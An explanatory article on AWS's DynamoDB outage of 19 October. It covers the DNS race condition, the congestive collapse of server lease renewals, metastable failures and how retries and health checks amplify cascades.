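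AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the system that automatically updates the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Several copies of one program apply these updates. On the night of 19 October, one copy was unusually slow, and while it worked, a second copy applied a newer update and began to delete older updates. The slow copy then replaced the new addresses with outdated addresses, which the second copy deleted, leaving DynamoDB with no address at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time.

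A check should have prevented this. Before starting, the slow copy confirmed that its update was newer than the one then in use, but it did not check again before replacing the addresses.

In the first wave of failures, every system that needed a new connection to DynamoDB through the missing address lost access at the same time, rather than one failure causing the next. The same happens when many agents depend on one faulty source. Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., after about two and a half hours, but the disruption continued for almost 12 more hours.

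The outage continued because of a backlog. AWS has a program that manages the physical servers on which customers' virtual machines run. It must regularly renew a record, called a lease, for each server, and it cannot start new virtual machines on a server without one. Renewal required DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring since the fault began. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before it could finish them, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". At 4:14 a.m., engineers began to limit incoming work and restart the program on selected machines, which emptied its queues. By 5:28 a.m., it had renewed every lease.

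*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "metastable" for failures of this kind. A temporary trigger pushes a system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger has gone. The AWS account doesn't use the word, but its description of the leases fits the definition. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022) attributes at least four of 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade to such failures.

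Retries are a common cause of cascades in cloud services. Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. Each user waits one second for an answer, then retries once before giving up. A short fault leaves a queue that takes more than a second to clear. Every answer now arrives too late, so every user retries and the server receives 1,600 requests a second. The queue keeps growing after the fault is over, and the server spends all its time on requests that users have already abandoned.

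With a normal load of 400 requests a second, the same fault would do no lasting harm, because retries would raise the load to only 800 and the queue would clear. In this example, the server recovers by itself if its normal load is below 500. Above that, it can run well for years until something creates a queue too long for it to clear. The two cases would look the same in the server's record of normal operation.

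At AWS, the backlog soon caused problems in other systems. The system that connects new virtual machines to the network had fallen behind, so some machines entered service before their connections were ready. Automatic health checks marked them as faulty and removed them, then restored them when a later check succeeded. This repeated switching overloaded the checking system, which delayed its checks and triggered another safeguard. That safeguard took capacity out of service in whole groups of data centres, even if the equipment there was healthy. Connection errors fell after engineers switched it off at 9:36 a.m.

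Each of these false alarms removed working capacity and left more work for the rest. AWS has said it will limit how much capacity a single load balancer (a program that divides traffic between machines) can remove when health checks fail. It also plans to slow incoming work to the affected virtual-machine systems as their queues grow.
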